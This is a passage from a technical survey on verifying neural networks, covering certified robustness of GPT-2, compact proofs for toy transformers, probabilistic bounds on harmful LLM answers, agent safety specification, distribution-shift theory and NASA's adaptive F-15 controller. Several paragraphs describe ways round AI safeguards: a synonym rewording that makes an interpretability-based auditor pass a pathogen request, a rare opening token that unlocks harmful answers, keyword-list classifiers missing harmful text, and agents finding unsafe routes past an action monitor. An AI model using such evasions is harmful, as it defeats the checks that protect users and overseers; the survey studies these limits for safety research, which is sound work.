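Beyond the first layer, the guarantees become weaker. Zhang and colleagues approximate several layers by a linear formula and need a limit on the error. The limit they can prove is very loose. On a four-layer test model, it was at least 75 times the error estimated from samples. In practice they use the sampled estimate, which they double for GPT-2 as a whole. They describe all their certified results as sound, and a search over 450 combinations of input and ε found no counterexample. But a sampled estimate can miss the worst case, even with a safety factor, so these results are not proofs in the sense used for image classifiers.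 On a version of GPT-2 with 355 million parameters, the method certified 41.1% of cases, while attacks failed on 90.9%, and each sample took about 45 minutes.

Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, used larger sets, built from the synonyms of each word, to check a tool that safety auditors might use. The tool is a second network that researchers train to translate the values inside a language model, which are hard to interpret, into features with readable labels. In one example, an auditor would block a request because the active features concern cultivating a pathogen. After a slight rewording, the active features concern workplace culture, and the auditor would let the request through.

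To measure how far such a translation can be trusted, Ladner and Althoff subtracted the second network's reconstruction from GPT-2's own values and used a verifier to bound the difference. In layer 1, they proved that the difference stays below 1 for every value. That is not very reassuring, because synonyms alone shifted GPT-2's values by similar amounts. The differences were larger in later layers, and attacks confirmed that they were real and not just the result of loose bounds. Retraining the second network with verification in mind cut the proved limit in layer 6 by about 90%, but only two or three of the 20 most active features provably stayed among the top 20. Part of the instability comes from GPT-2 itself, whose predicted next token changed in 21% of sentences when one word was replaced by a synonym.

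These proofs cover one layer at a time. Ladner and Althoff say that verifiers cannot yet handle the full model, so they built the input set for each layer from sampled values. To join the proofs, they would have to show that every possible output of one layer lies inside the input set assumed for the next. For layer 6, the assumed set was about five times too small.

Long inputs make bounds even looser in some designs. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) examines small models that carry a running memory from word to word. The experiment changed one word, up to 1,024 words before the prediction, and measured how large a change the verifier could certify. Interval bounds collapsed for two older designs, the GRU and the LSTM. Zonotopes did somewhat better, but at the longest distance the change they could certify was still at least a tenth of its original size on only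 24% of the LSTM documents and none of the GRU documents. Interval bounds did not collapse on two newer designs, which update each stored value separately with a nonnegative factor. Choosing a suitable architecture before training could therefore make a model much easier to verify.

### Compact proofs

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, started with transformers small enough to understand almost completely. Each of their 151 models reads four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and has to return the largest. The models have one layer, one attention head and about 8,300 parameters. The property covers every input, not just those near an example:

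(number of sequences answered correctly) / 64⁴ ≥ b

Running the model on all 16,777,216 sequences proves its exact accuracy, which is 99.92% on average. But adding a fifth number to the input would multiply the computation by about 80, so Gross and colleagues looked for shorter proofs.

The researchers first worked out how the models find the maximum. The attention head gives larger numbers more weight, almost regardless of their position, and copies each number into the output in proportion to its weight. Raising a number by 1 multiplies its weight by about 3.4. For the input (10, 40, 39, 5), the 40 gets about 77% of the weight and the 39 gets nearly all the rest, so the model returns 40.

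This explanation shortens the proof. Because attention averages over the tokens, two different smaller numbers cannot push the model further toward a wrong answer than the worse of them could alone. The proof can therefore cover (12, 50, 7, 30) by checking only sequences that keep the maximum, 50, and the final number, 30, and contain at most one other number from the original. Ignoring order and repetition, there are at most 64³ = 262,144 such combinations of three numbers. The resulting "cubic" proof is about four million times shorter than trying every sequence, and still guarantees 95.31% accuracy.

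Even shorter proofs avoid going through all the combinations of three. Some replace part of the model with a simpler formula and assume the worst about whatever the formula leaves out:

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy proved, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Try every sequence | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Cubic | 34 million | 95.31% |
| Sub-cubic | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, without regrouping terms | 2 million | 34.9% |
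| Simplified attention and direct path, tailored error bounds | 2 million | 61.0% |
| Simplified attention and direct path, standard error bounds | 4 million | 0.0003% |

The regrouping corrects a fault also found in interval arithmetic, which bounds two parts of a formula separately even when both depend on the same quantity. Someone who knows which quantity the parts share can combine those terms before taking the minimum. Here that knowledge doubled the guaranteed accuracy with about the same amount of computation. The guarantee in the last row is worthless because a model that always answered 63 would be right 6% of the time.

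Katz and colleagues considered manual reasoning about large networks impossible. Compact proofs partly get around this: researchers find a purpose for each component after training and then prove something about it, much as Turing did for the instructions in the factorial routine. The length of the proof and the accuracy it guarantees also measure how good the explanation is. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends the method for this reason and cites follow-up work by Wu and others (2024) and Jaburi and others (2025).

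Extending the approach to deeper networks will be difficult because of what Gross and colleagues call compounding structureless errors. In their models, one pattern accounts for almost all of the attention scores and is about 620 times stronger than the next. Replacing the table of scores with this pattern introduces only a small error. But the table is a product of several matrices, and when they simplified each matrix separately, the worst-case error became orders of magnitude larger than the real one and they lost the guarantee. In the trained model the small errors mostly do not accumulate, but nobody has a short explanation of why, and there may not be one. GPT-2 has many more places for such errors to build up, and it has components that these toy models lack.

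Finding the largest of four numbers was also an unusually convenient task to verify because, unlike answering questions, it can be defined by a formula and checked by computer on every input.

### Bounding the chance of a bad answer

Other methods treat the language model as a source of probabilities, without analysing its weights. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) fix one prompt and ask how likely the model is to give a harmful answer. A separate program, a larger model or a human moderator classifies answers as harmful or not.

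The simplest method is to sample answers and count the harmful ones. If n answers are all harmless, then with 95% confidence the probability of a harmful answer is at most

1 − 0.025^(1/n)

For 69 answers, that is about 5.2%. Lowering it to one in a million would take about 3.7 million harmless answers in a row to the same prompt. The result is a statistical guarantee, like the one from randomized smoothing.

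A lower bound on the probability of a harmful answer, by contrast, can be proved. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If the first token has probability 0.01, the second 0.002, and the answer is already harmful at that point, every continuation is harmful too, and this branch contributes 0.00002. The true probability is at least the sum of these contributions from all the branches found. The search may use any heuristic to choose branches, since missing some only lowers the bound. Nazeri and colleagues guide the search with a direction in the model's internal values that they associate with harmful answers.

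One study tested Llama 3.2, a model with 3 billion parameters, on a request for the ingredients of an explosive. At one setting, a search through the model's possible answers proved that the probability of a harmful answer was at least 4.25 × 10⁻⁷, or about one in 2.4 million, while sampling with the same amount of computation gave an upper limit of 5.2%, more than 100,000 times higher. Only the upper limit could support a claim of safety, and it is statistical rather than proved. The lower limit shows that harmful answers are possible, which can still be useful. In one experiment, the search found an unlikely opening token, "IAA", after which the model gave harmful answers that ordinary sampling would almost never reveal.

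In these experiments, an answer usually counted as harmful if it contained a word from a short list. For a prompt about breaking into a neighbour's Wi-Fi, the list included Scapy, a general-purpose networking tool. One answer warned that such hacking was illegal but counted as harmful because it then named Scapy among packages for network-related tasks. Detailed instructions that avoided the listed words would have counted as harmless. The bound is exact for the presence of listed words, but how well it reflects harm depends on the list.

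*Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (2026) uses a similar tree but obtains certified lower and upper bounds on the probability of a violation. The method turns the explored part of the tree into a Markov chain, a set of states with fixed probabilities of moving between them, and passes it to PRISM, an established verifier for such chains. Suppose the explored branches carry 97% of the probability and 2% leads to a violation. The true probability of a violation is then between 2% and 5%, because anywhere from none to all of the unexplored 3% could lead to one. One application is a model that writes chemical structures as strings of symbols, where a program can check whether a string follows the notation.

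The interval becomes wide for long, open-ended text. If the explored tokens cover 99% of the probability at every step, the explored sequences cover 28% of the total probability after 128 steps, so the interval is 72 percentage points wide.

### Size and specification

| Model | Parameters | What the guarantee covers |
|---|---|---|
| safeNLP classifier | 4,000 | Same class throughout a box of 30 numbers |
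| Largest of four numbers | 8,300 | Minimum accuracy over all inputs |
| GPT-2 | 124 million | Attention in the first layer, or the match between a single layer and its translation into features |
| Llama 3.2 | 3 billion | Probability of certain words after one prompt |

GPT-3, from 2020, had 175 billion parameters, about 1,400 times as many as this version of GPT-2. Developers of the strongest current models mostly keep the sizes secret. But the guarantees for Llama show that size alone does not rule out guarantees. The size of the tree of possible answers depends on the vocabulary and the length of the answer, so a larger model makes each step slower but adds no branches. A faster verifier would have found counterexamples for GPT-2 sooner, but it would not have made the model robust to synonyms.

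The main obstacle to verifying agents, language models that take actions through software tools, may be writing down the rules they must follow. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing safe behaviour, and identifies specification as the bottleneck. Users state requirements in ordinary language, but verifiers need formulas, so researchers often use a language model to translate. On one benchmark, only about a quarter to a third of the translations into a formal planning language had the intended meaning.

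Suppose a rule requires users to authenticate before an agent opens their data. A translator might produce a formula that accepts any past login, when the author meant a login in the current session. The verifier could then correctly prove that a plan satisfies the formula, and the agent would open the data for someone who had not logged in since last year.

Rules about single actions can also miss the danger in a whole plan. In one study that Dantas and colleagues describe, a monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. The exact figures may not be reliable. Dantas and colleagues give seven of the field's nine main claims their lowest certainty rating, since each rests on only one or two studies in narrow domains.

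## Image recognition under unfamiliar conditions: what can be guaranteed when the data change

Turning a requirement into a formula is also the main difficulty with photographs taken in snow, in fog or in a country the designers never visited. Researchers have tried to get around this by training a second network to learn from examples what the change looks like, or by bounding how often the classifier fails instead of proving something about every picture.

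### Learning the specification from examples

Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*, trained a generator, a network that produces altered versions of a picture. One of their generators learned to shear, or slant, handwritten digits. It takes an unaltered picture c and a list z of eight numbers that control the details of the shear. The specification for a classifier f is then

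{ z is within δ of zero }

r ← f(G(c, z))

{ the class with the highest score in r is the correct label of c }

A verifier can treat G and f as a single network with eight unknowns, whereas a pixel-distance property of the same digit has 784. The generator's last layer makes verification difficult because it has an S-shaped activation function for every pixel. Wu and colleagues enclosed each curve between straight lines and tightened the lines after each false alarm, much as Pulina and Tacchella did with their boxes.

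They tested 100 correctly classified pictures for each kind of change, with a limit of 20 minutes per picture. The table gives the number of proofs for some of these changes:

| Pictures | Change | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.2 | δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Brightness | 99 | 96 | 89 |
| Digits | Rotation | 51 | 11 | 1 |
| Digits | Shear | 76 | 4 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10 | Brightness | 97 | 96 | 86 |
| CIFAR-10 | Fog | 84 | 64 | 11 |

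Even the proofs in the last column cover only a small share of the variations the generators can produce. When such a generator runs without restrictions, each of the eight numbers follows a bell curve with standard deviation 1. All eight fall within 0.5 of zero in only about one draw in 2,200, so a proof for δ = 0.5 covers at most that share of the variations.

Training on sheared pictures made a digit classifier much more accurate on them and increased the share of its answers that could be proved. An ordinary classifier got 97.9% of unaltered test pictures right but only 71.6% of sheared ones. A classifier trained with sheared pictures from a generator got 96.5% of the sheared ones right, and Wu and colleagues proved 86.6% of its answers at δ = 0.1, compared with 62.4% for the ordinary classifier. Accuracy did not reliably predict how many answers could be proved. Two other training methods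 gave similar accuracy on sheared digits, 78.7% and 79.5%, but the share of answers proved was 37.0% for the first and 73.8% for the second.

The shear problems, whose networks have 342,000 to 855,000 parameters, are now a benchmark in the verification competition. Ladner and colleagues report that in 2026 six tools settled all 72 problems, with 64 proofs and 8 counterexamples, under time limits averaging five minutes per problem. Even the baseline tool SuperSimple settled 61. The verifier no longer limits the method for networks of this size.

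The theorem covers only pictures that the generator G can produce. A proof about shear doesn't cover rotation or a smudged lens, and strictly it doesn't cover real sheared digits either. Wu and colleagues cite a result that a generator of this type comes close to most real altered pictures under favourable conditions, but they warn that these conditions may not hold in practice. They want people to inspect the counterexamples, since each may reveal a fault in the classifier or the generator. They also point out that examples of a new condition, such as pictures of the same street at different times of day, can be expensive to collect. The generator cannot be trained for a condition that nobody has thought to photograph.

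### Counting failures

A statistical guarantee, like the sampled limits on harmful answers from language models, needs no description of the change. Run the classifier on n pictures drawn independently from the setting where it will work, and suppose it gets all of them right. If its true failure rate were ε or more, the probability of such a clean record would be at most

(1 − ε)ⁿ ≤ e^(−εn)

To make this no larger than δ (here the accepted risk of a wrong conclusion, with no connection to the generator's δ), the tester needs

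n ≥ ln(1/δ)/ε

At 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and ln(1/δ) = ln(20) is about 3. So 300 correct answers in a row support a failure rate below 1%, and 3,000 support a rate below 0.1%. Aviation rules associate catastrophic failures with a rate of about one per billion flight hours. To support a rate below one per billion pictures, a tester needs about three billion correctly labelled pictures and no failures. At ten pictures a second, that test takes nine and a half years. A single failure raises the requirement to about 4.7 billion pictures.

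This calculation applies to a single classifier that has already been trained. Learning theory can also bound the error of whatever classifier a training method will produce, but *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI* describes the number of samples needed for meaningful guarantees of that kind as prohibitively large.

All of this assumes that the test pictures and the pictures in use come from the same distribution. Total variation measures how far two distributions differ: it is the largest gap τ between the probabilities they give to the same event. "The classifier gets this picture wrong" is one such event, so its probability in use can exceed its probability in the tests by at most τ:

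failure rate in use ≤ ε + τ

Suppose the classifier was tested on summer pictures, and 1% of the pictures in use show snow while the rest come from the same distribution as the test pictures. Then τ is 0.01. The three billion tests bounded the failure rate at 0.0000001%, and adding τ raises the bound for use to 1.0000001%, ten million times higher. The true rate would be about that high if the classifier failed on every snowy picture. It may handle snow perfectly well, but the summer pictures provide no evidence about this.

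### A bound for a new setting

Total variation has two drawbacks, according to Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. Nobody can estimate it accurately from finite samples of arbitrary distributions, and it counts every difference between two settings, including ones that no classifier under consideration would react to. (Tian (2024), in *Lecture 2*, gives a total-variation bound for learned classifiers, with a separate term for changes in the right answers.)

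Ben-David and colleagues replaced it with a measure tied to a family H of classifiers, for instance all networks with a given structure. For a two-class problem, their bound on any classifier h in H is

error in new setting ≤ error in old setting + D + λ

To find D, take any two classifiers in H and compare how often they disagree on old pictures with how often they disagree on new ones. D is the largest such gap over all pairs. To find λ, add each classifier's errors in the two settings and take the smallest sum. Call the classifier that achieves it h*. The proof is short:

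1. If h is wrong on a new picture, then either h* is wrong too or the two disagree. So the new error of h is at most the new error of h* plus their disagreement on new pictures.
2. Their disagreement on new pictures is at most their disagreement on old pictures plus D.
3. They can disagree on an old picture only if at least one of them is wrong. So their disagreement there is at most the old error of h plus the old error of h*.

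Adding these up gives the bound, because the two errors of h* make up λ.

Labelled pictures from the old setting are enough to estimate the old error. Estimating D requires pictures from both settings but no labels, and in practice researchers approximate it by training a classifier to tell old pictures from new ones. Nobody can measure λ without labelled data from the new setting, because it includes an error there. For example, people in much of Europe write the digit 1 with a long upstroke, which can make it look like an American 7, so the same picture may be a 1 in Europe and a 7 in America. Any classifier that reads it correctly in one place is wrong in the other, so λ is large, and researchers cannot detect this from unlabelled European digits, however many they collect.

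Even estimating D can take a lot of data. With m unlabelled pictures from each setting, the estimate adds a margin of

4·√((2d·ln(2m) + ln(2/δ))/m)

where d is the VC dimension of H, the largest number of inputs that classifiers in H can label in every possible way. For d = 1,000 and a million pictures from each setting, the margin is 68 percentage points, so the bound is close to useless. Families of image networks generally have much larger VC dimensions than that.

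### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and others developed from the late 1990s, gives weaker but still useful guarantees and needs far fewer pictures. It returns a set of possible answers, such as "cat or dog", and guarantees how often the set contains the right one.

Suppose 99 labelled pictures were kept out of training. Each gets a score of 1 minus the probability that the classifier gave to the right class, so a high score means a poor prediction. Let q be the 90th lowest score. For a new picture, the method returns every class whose score would be at most q. If q is 0.8, it returns every class with a probability of at least 0.2.

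The set contains the right answer at least 90% of the time. If the new picture and the other 99 come from the same source in no particular order, the new picture's score is equally likely to hold any of the 100 places when the scores are ranked. It is therefore among the lowest 90 with probability 90%, or more if there are ties. This holds for any classifier, including a network of any size, as long as the 100 pictures are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them would not change their probabilities. They are no longer exchangeable if the setting changes between the 99th picture and the 100th.

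The guarantee is also an average over all pictures. If 10% of them are night scenes, the sets can omit the right answer for every night scene while the guarantee still holds. If the method is then used where every picture is a night scene, the sets may never contain the right answer.

In 2019 Ryan Tibshirani and others published a weighted form for such cases. It weights each calibration picture by how many times as common that kind of picture is in the new setting as in the old one. Suppose there are 100 calibration pictures, 90 by day and 10 by night, and every night picture scores higher than every day picture. If half of the pictures in the new setting are night scenes, night pictures are five times as common as before and get a weight of 5, while day pictures get 5/9, so each group has a total weight of 50. The unweighted method would set q at the lowest night score and miss the right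 answer for about 91% of night scenes. The weighted method adds the new picture's own weight at the top, as a precaution, and raises q until 90% of the total weight lies at or below it. This puts q at the ninth-lowest of the ten night scores, and the sets contain the right answer about 91% of the time overall.

This weighting replaces exchangeability with two other assumptions. The first is that the right answer for any given picture is the same in both settings, a condition called covariate shift, which the European 1 violates. The second is that the weights are known. They are easy to determine for day and night, but for general photographs they have to be estimated, and the 90% guarantee then depends on the estimate. Snow that never occurred in the old setting would need an infinite weight. A user who knows this can have the method return all the classes, which is a valid but uninformative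 answer.

### Why some assumption about the new setting is unavoidable

It would be natural to hope that a cleverer method could do without such assumptions. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, proved limits that apply to every method. The learner in their theorems receives labelled pictures from the old setting and unlabelled pictures from the new one. They considered three assumptions:

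- The unlabelled pictures in the two settings are similar (small D).
- Some classifier in H does well in both settings (small λ).
- A given picture has the same right answer in both settings (covariate shift).

Small D and small λ together are enough, as the bound above shows. Covariate shift cannot stand in for either of them.

A simple example, in which each picture is reduced to one number, its brightness, shows why small λ is necessary. In the old setting the brightness is always odd and the right answer is always "no". In the new setting the brightness is always even. If H consists of rules that divide the brightness scale at a single point, these rules can barely separate the two settings, so D is small. No picture occurs in both settings, so covariate shift holds automatically. But the right answer for the even numbers could be "no" throughout or "yes" throughout. The learner receives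 the same data in either case, and whatever it answers, its error rates in the two cases add up to 100%, so at least one of them is 50% or higher.

Small D is necessary for a similar reason. Suppose all the old pictures are dark and their correct answer is always "yes", while all the new pictures are bright. The rules "always yes" and "yes only for dark pictures" both fit the old data perfectly but give opposite answers on every new picture. Whichever rule is correct makes no errors in either setting, so λ is zero, but the learner cannot tell which rule that is.

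The interleaved numbers are a contrived example, but Ben-David and colleagues argue that much the same problem arises with real pictures, because there are so many possible pictures that the same one hardly ever appears in both samples. Covariate shift is then consistent with almost any labels.

They also showed that reweighting, the idea behind weighted conformal prediction, can backfire. Suppose brightness runs from 0 to 1 in the old setting, and the right answer is "yes" up to 0.97, "no" from there to 0.99, and "yes" above that. New pictures all lie above 0.99. The best rule with a single cutoff for the old data answers "yes" below 0.97 and "no" above, and is wrong 1% of the time. Reweighting concentrates on the old pictures above 0.99 and switches the answer there to "yes". The learner's data are the same whether the right answer for the new pictures is still "yes" or has changed to "no",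 but the switch cuts the error rate on them from 100% to zero in the first case and raises it from zero to 100% in the second.

Another popular approach trains a network to convert pictures into internal features that look alike for both settings. Zhao, Tachet Des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representations for Domain Adaptation*, constructed a simple counterexample in which the features match and the error in the old setting is low, but the classifier still fails in the new setting. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) restates the underlying limit, which is that making two sets of pictures look similar cannot create labels for a region where the old data had none.

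### Detecting unfamiliar pictures

A classifier that can't label unfamiliar pictures correctly could perhaps still detect them and pass them to a person. Detectors usually compute a score, such as the classifier's highest class probability or the distance to the nearest training picture, and raise an alarm when the score is unusual. The rank argument from conformal prediction limits the rate of false alarms. If a detector compares each new picture with 999 familiar ones and raises the alarm only when the new picture is among the ten most unusual of the 1,000, at most 1% of familiar pictures will set it off, provided they are exchangeable with the 999.

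There is no matching guarantee that the detector catches the unfamiliar ones. In 2022 Zhen Fang and others examined when a learner could acquire one. Their learner trains only on familiar examples. It has to classify familiar inputs and flag unfamiliar ones, and with enough examples its error should approach that of the best rule in its family. Whether this is possible depends on what one assumes about the unfamiliar inputs:

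| Assumption about the unfamiliar inputs | Can the learner succeed? |
|---|---|
| None | No, for any family that offers a real choice between accepting and flagging |
| They overlap with familiar inputs, and the family has one rule that is perfect on familiar inputs and another that is perfect on unfamiliar ones | No |
| They never overlap with familiar inputs, but the family has a finite VC dimension, can accept unlimited inputs and can flag any given one | No, not for all such cases |
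| They never overlap, there are finitely many possible inputs, and the family contains essentially every rule | Yes |

When familiar and unfamiliar pictures overlap, the best decision about an ambiguous picture depends on how common unfamiliar pictures are in use, and the training data contain no information about that. Detection can fail even without overlap. Suppose each available rule accepts everything below some brightness and flags the rest. Familiar pictures have brightness 1 or 3, half of each, and unfamiliar ones have brightness 2. Any rule that accepts 3 also accepts 2. If 10% of the pictures in use are unfamiliar, the best rule accepts everything and errs 10% of the time. If 90% are unfamiliar, that rule errs 90% of the time, while flagging everything from 2 upwards errs only 5% of the time. The learner sees the same familiar pictures in both cases, so it cannot tell which rule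 is better.

The positive result in the last row has limited practical value. A learner that may use any rule can memorise the pictures it has seen and flag all others. There are so many possible digit pictures that this learner would flag almost every new one, even those of a familiar kind, however long it realistically ran.

The requirement in these theorems is arguably too strict, because a single number of examples must suffice for every possible pair of familiar and unfamiliar distributions. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) distinguishes this uniform requirement from a non-uniform one, in which the number may depend on the distributions. Suppose unfamiliar pictures always lie at least some distance from all the familiar ones. A detector that flags anything far from its training examples, and slowly reduces the permitted distance as examples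 accumulate, will eventually catch them. A smaller gap requires more examples, and because the user does not know the gap, they cannot tell when the detector has become reliable.

### Guarantees with narrower promises

The impossibility results still allow guarantees that assume more, claim less or use data from the new setting. *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts* (2022), for example, assumes more by limiting the shift's Wasserstein distance, the average distance one would have to move the old pictures to turn them into the new ones. This distance suits gradual changes better than total variation does. If every picture becomes slightly brighter, the old and new collections may have no picture in common, in which case τ is 1, but the Wasserstein distance is small.

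The method adds random noise to each picture, as randomized smoothing does. With noise of standard deviation σ, moving a picture by a small L2 distance w changes the probability of a correct answer by at most about 0.4·w/σ. The same limit holds for accuracy over all pictures, with w as the average distance. For σ = 0.5 and an average distance of 0.1, accuracy falls by at most 8 percentage points, as long as the moved pictures keep their labels. The method works with any network and handles some transformations, such as changes of colour, that change pixel values a lot. But someone has to choose the distance in advance, and the paper leaves weather patterns and facial expressions to future work.

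Measurements suggest that the worst cases in these theorems are not typical, though the evidence is mixed. Alhamoud, Hammoud and colleagues (2022), in *Generalizability of Adversarial Robustness Under Distribution Shifts*, trained robust classifiers on several kinds of pictures and tested them on a kind they had not seen. Certified robustness carried over to the new kind, but the similarity of the pictures' appearance had little to do with how well it carried over. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) is less encouraging. Training methods that protected classifiers against artificial changes brought little or no consistent benefit on shifts in real photographs. Only larger training sets helped broadly, and even a thousand times more data fell far short of closing the accuracy gap. I would give this second result more weight when deciding whether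 to trust a proof about simulated fog once the classifier is used on a real road, although the result is several years old and classifiers have improved since.

Abstaining is a way of claiming less, and it fits the operational design domains used in aviation. How much it helps depends on how many unfamiliar pictures slip through. If a share u of pictures is unfamiliar and the detector misses a share m of those, then

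failure rate ≤ ε + u·m

where ε is the failure rate on familiar pictures. With one unfamiliar picture in a thousand, keeping the second term to one in a billion means missing at most one in a million. By the earlier formula, testing that takes three million unfamiliar pictures without a miss, and they have to resemble the unfamiliar pictures the system will actually meet.

Unlabelled data from the new setting can make it possible to test how well a detector catches pictures from unknown classes. In 2018 Si Liu and others considered a stream of pictures in which a known maximum share belongs to unknown classes. Suppose the share is 10%, and a detector flags 1% of familiar pictures and 8% of the stream. Familiar pictures account for 0.9 percentage points of that 8%, so the unfamiliar ones account for 7.1 out of a possible 10, and the detector catches about 71% of them. Liu and others turned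 this idea into a guarantee on the detection rate, which holds only if the share of unknown classes has a known limit and future pictures resemble those in the stream.

For classification, how much new data a learner needs depends on what else it can assume. Ben-David and Urner, in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, proved that the total number of pictures needed can grow without limit as the number of possible pictures grows, even under very strong assumptions about how the settings are related. They also found cases in which most of the pictures needed can be unlabelled ones from the new setting, which are often much easier to get. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) notes that this can change drastically when the learner also has some labels from the new setting.

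For modest targets, the simplest remedy is to label a few hundred pictures from the new setting. If the classifier makes no errors on 300 randomly chosen pictures, we can conclude with 95% confidence that its failure rate there is below 1%. This calculation does not require D or λ, and it works for any new setting, such as snow or European digits. The conclusion applies only to that setting and that version of the classifier. If the developers retrain the classifier on those 300 pictures, they need a fresh sample to test the new version.

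## Controllers that keep learning: adaptive flight control and safety shields

In early 2006, NASA began testing a neural network controller on an F-15. The network's weights changed 80 times a second, so nobody could label fresh data for each update, as developers can when they retrain an image classifier. The project, the Intelligent Flight Control System, aimed to keep a damaged aircraft flyable. A jammed control surface changes how an aircraft responds, and designers cannot prepare a separate controller for every kind of damage.

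### How the F-15 adapted

When the pilot moves the stick, a reference model calculates how a well-behaved aircraft would rotate in response. A conventional controller then works out how to move the control surfaces, using a simplified model of the F-15, and corrects the errors it measures. The neural network adds a further correction u, a weighted sum of inputs such as the angle of attack and the pilot's commands:

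u = w₁b₁ + w₂b₂ + … + wₙbₙ

There were separate networks for roll, pitch and yaw. Every 0.0125 seconds, each weight changed by

Δw = −G·(z·b + L·|z|·w)·Δt

where z measures how far the aircraft's motion is from the reference model, G sets the speed of learning, and L pulls the weights back towards zero. The rule needs no information about what has broken.

NASA simulated damage in flight in two ways. The first used the canards, small extra wings in front of the main ones, to make the aircraft less stable. Results for this failure appear in Bosworth (2008), in *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft*. One measure of stability is how far the strength of the pitch control loop could fall before the aircraft became unstable. Converted from decibels, the measurements were:

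| Canard setting (more negative is less stable) | Tolerable fall without adaptation | Tolerable fall with adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 46% | 52% |
| −1.0 | 30% | 53% |
| −1.25 | 25% | 41% |
| −1.5 | 18% | 44% |

The network clearly helped, but its weights did not settle. When the pilot repeated one test manoeuvre at the −1.5 setting, the weights kept changing and made the control loop even stronger. This reduces a different safety margin, at high frequencies, and could eventually make the airframe vibrate. The learning rule did not measure these margins, so it would have reacted only after oscillations began. Bosworth could calculate the margins only by holding the weights at their average values, so the last column does not account for their continuing changes.

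The second kind of damage was a locked left stabilator, one half of the moving tail. A pitch command then produces half the expected pitching force and a strong unwanted roll. In *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project* (Bosworth and Williams-Hayes, 2007), two pilots flew in formation and rated the aircraft from 1 (excellent) to 10 (loss of control). For one pilot, the network made the aircraft more responsive and cut the unwanted roll by about 30%. The other pilot rated sideways control 7 with the network at two of the three failure settings, but had rated precise tracking at those settings 4 and 3 without it. This pilot had experienced a pilot-induced oscillation, in which the pilot's corrections fall out of step with the aircraft's motion and keep it swinging.

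A weight that fed rolling motion into the pitch controls caused the oscillation. A larger weight in the roll network would have cancelled the effect. But engineers had disabled learning for any error below 120% of what a healthy aircraft showed in fairly aggressive manoeuvres, to stop the networks from adapting constantly to small errors. The roll errors during the oscillation stayed below this threshold, so the weight in the roll network hardly changed.

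The pilots were adapting too. One rated the locked stabilator 6 and 5 on the first attempt and 3 and 3 on a later flight, both times with the network off. During the formation task, the pilot had unconsciously begun to move the stick diagonally. A proof about the whole aircraft would therefore have to cover the pilot's learning as well as the network's.

In *Flight Test Comparison of Different Adaptive Augmentations of Fault Tolerant Control Laws*, Burken, Hanson and colleagues (2009) explain a deeper fault in the first design. One input to the network contained the same error that drove its learning, so that input's weight tended to grow in one direction. A delay of 50 to 60 milliseconds between the network and the flight computer could turn this growth into an oscillation, which increased the error and made the weight grow still faster. They removed the input and made several other changes.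 With the stabilator locked, the average rating for precise tracking was 4 without a network, 5 with the first network and 3 with the redesigned one. They caution that a definitive rating would need more data.

### How NASA checked it

Larson, Burken and colleagues, in *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test*, cite a Lyapunov proof that the design keeps the tracking error and the weights bounded. The proof is about the learning rule, so it still holds when the weights change. But the first network had the same guarantee and still produced oscillations. An aircraft that swings from side to side by a constant amount has a bounded error, so the proof would not have ruled out the oscillations the pilot experienced, even if all its assumptions had held in flight.

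NASA relied on more conventional checks for the rest. Engineers tested the software against written requirements in a simulator, where pilots also flew it before the real flights. The network ran on a single processor with no backup, so the main worry was that a fault would suddenly drive a control surface to its limit and hold it there.

The first safeguard switched the network off when the aircraft was outside its permitted conditions. In a simulated nose-up fault, it acted at 6 g (six times the acceleration of gravity), but the aircraft's momentum carried it to about 10.5 g. Larson and colleagues therefore added a "floating limiter", which places a window around the network's command. The command can jump freely inside the window, but the window moves slowly. If the command pushes against the edge, learning stops, and after a fraction of a second the conventional controller takes over.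 The limiter kept the simulated fault to about 2.3 g. In some simulations of severe failures, it also switched off a network that was working properly. A NASA summary by Bosworth lists only one cause of safety disengagements in flight: very aggressive pilot inputs.

Gupta, Guenther and colleagues developed a monitor that estimates how uncertain the network's output is. In a simulated canard failure, the uncertainty interval was narrow at first, widened sharply after the failure and narrowed again as the network adapted. The interval helps show whether learning has finished, but it is weaker evidence of safety, because it can also be narrow when the network has settled on a correction that makes the aircraft oscillate.

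Most of the methods available at the time were like these. Schumann and Liu's 2010 volume *Applications of Neural Networks in High Assurance Systems*, which Russell and colleagues cited, collected evaluation methods from several industries. One of its chapters, *Stability, Convergence, and Verification and Validation Challenges*, examines how a learning rule behaves when the aircraft has dynamics that the model leaves out.

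### Proofs about a network that changes

A proof about a trained network applies to only one set of weights. The simplest response to an update is to verify the new network from scratch, which may be practical for a network that retrains every night. But the F-15's weights would have changed 9,280 times in the 116 seconds that the 2026 verification competition allows for a single ACAS Xu problem.

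Incremental verification reuses parts of the old proof. Earlier sections proved that

g(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5)

never exceeds 0.6 for x between −1 and 1. Its true maximum is 0.5, which leaves 0.1 to spare. Suppose an update raises the first weight from 1 to 1.05. The output can then rise by at most 0.05, so the new network never exceeds 0.55 and the property still holds. A second update of the same size brings the limit to exactly 0.6. After a third, the network returns 0.65 for x = 1, and the property is false. Small updates are cheap to check until they have used up the margin.

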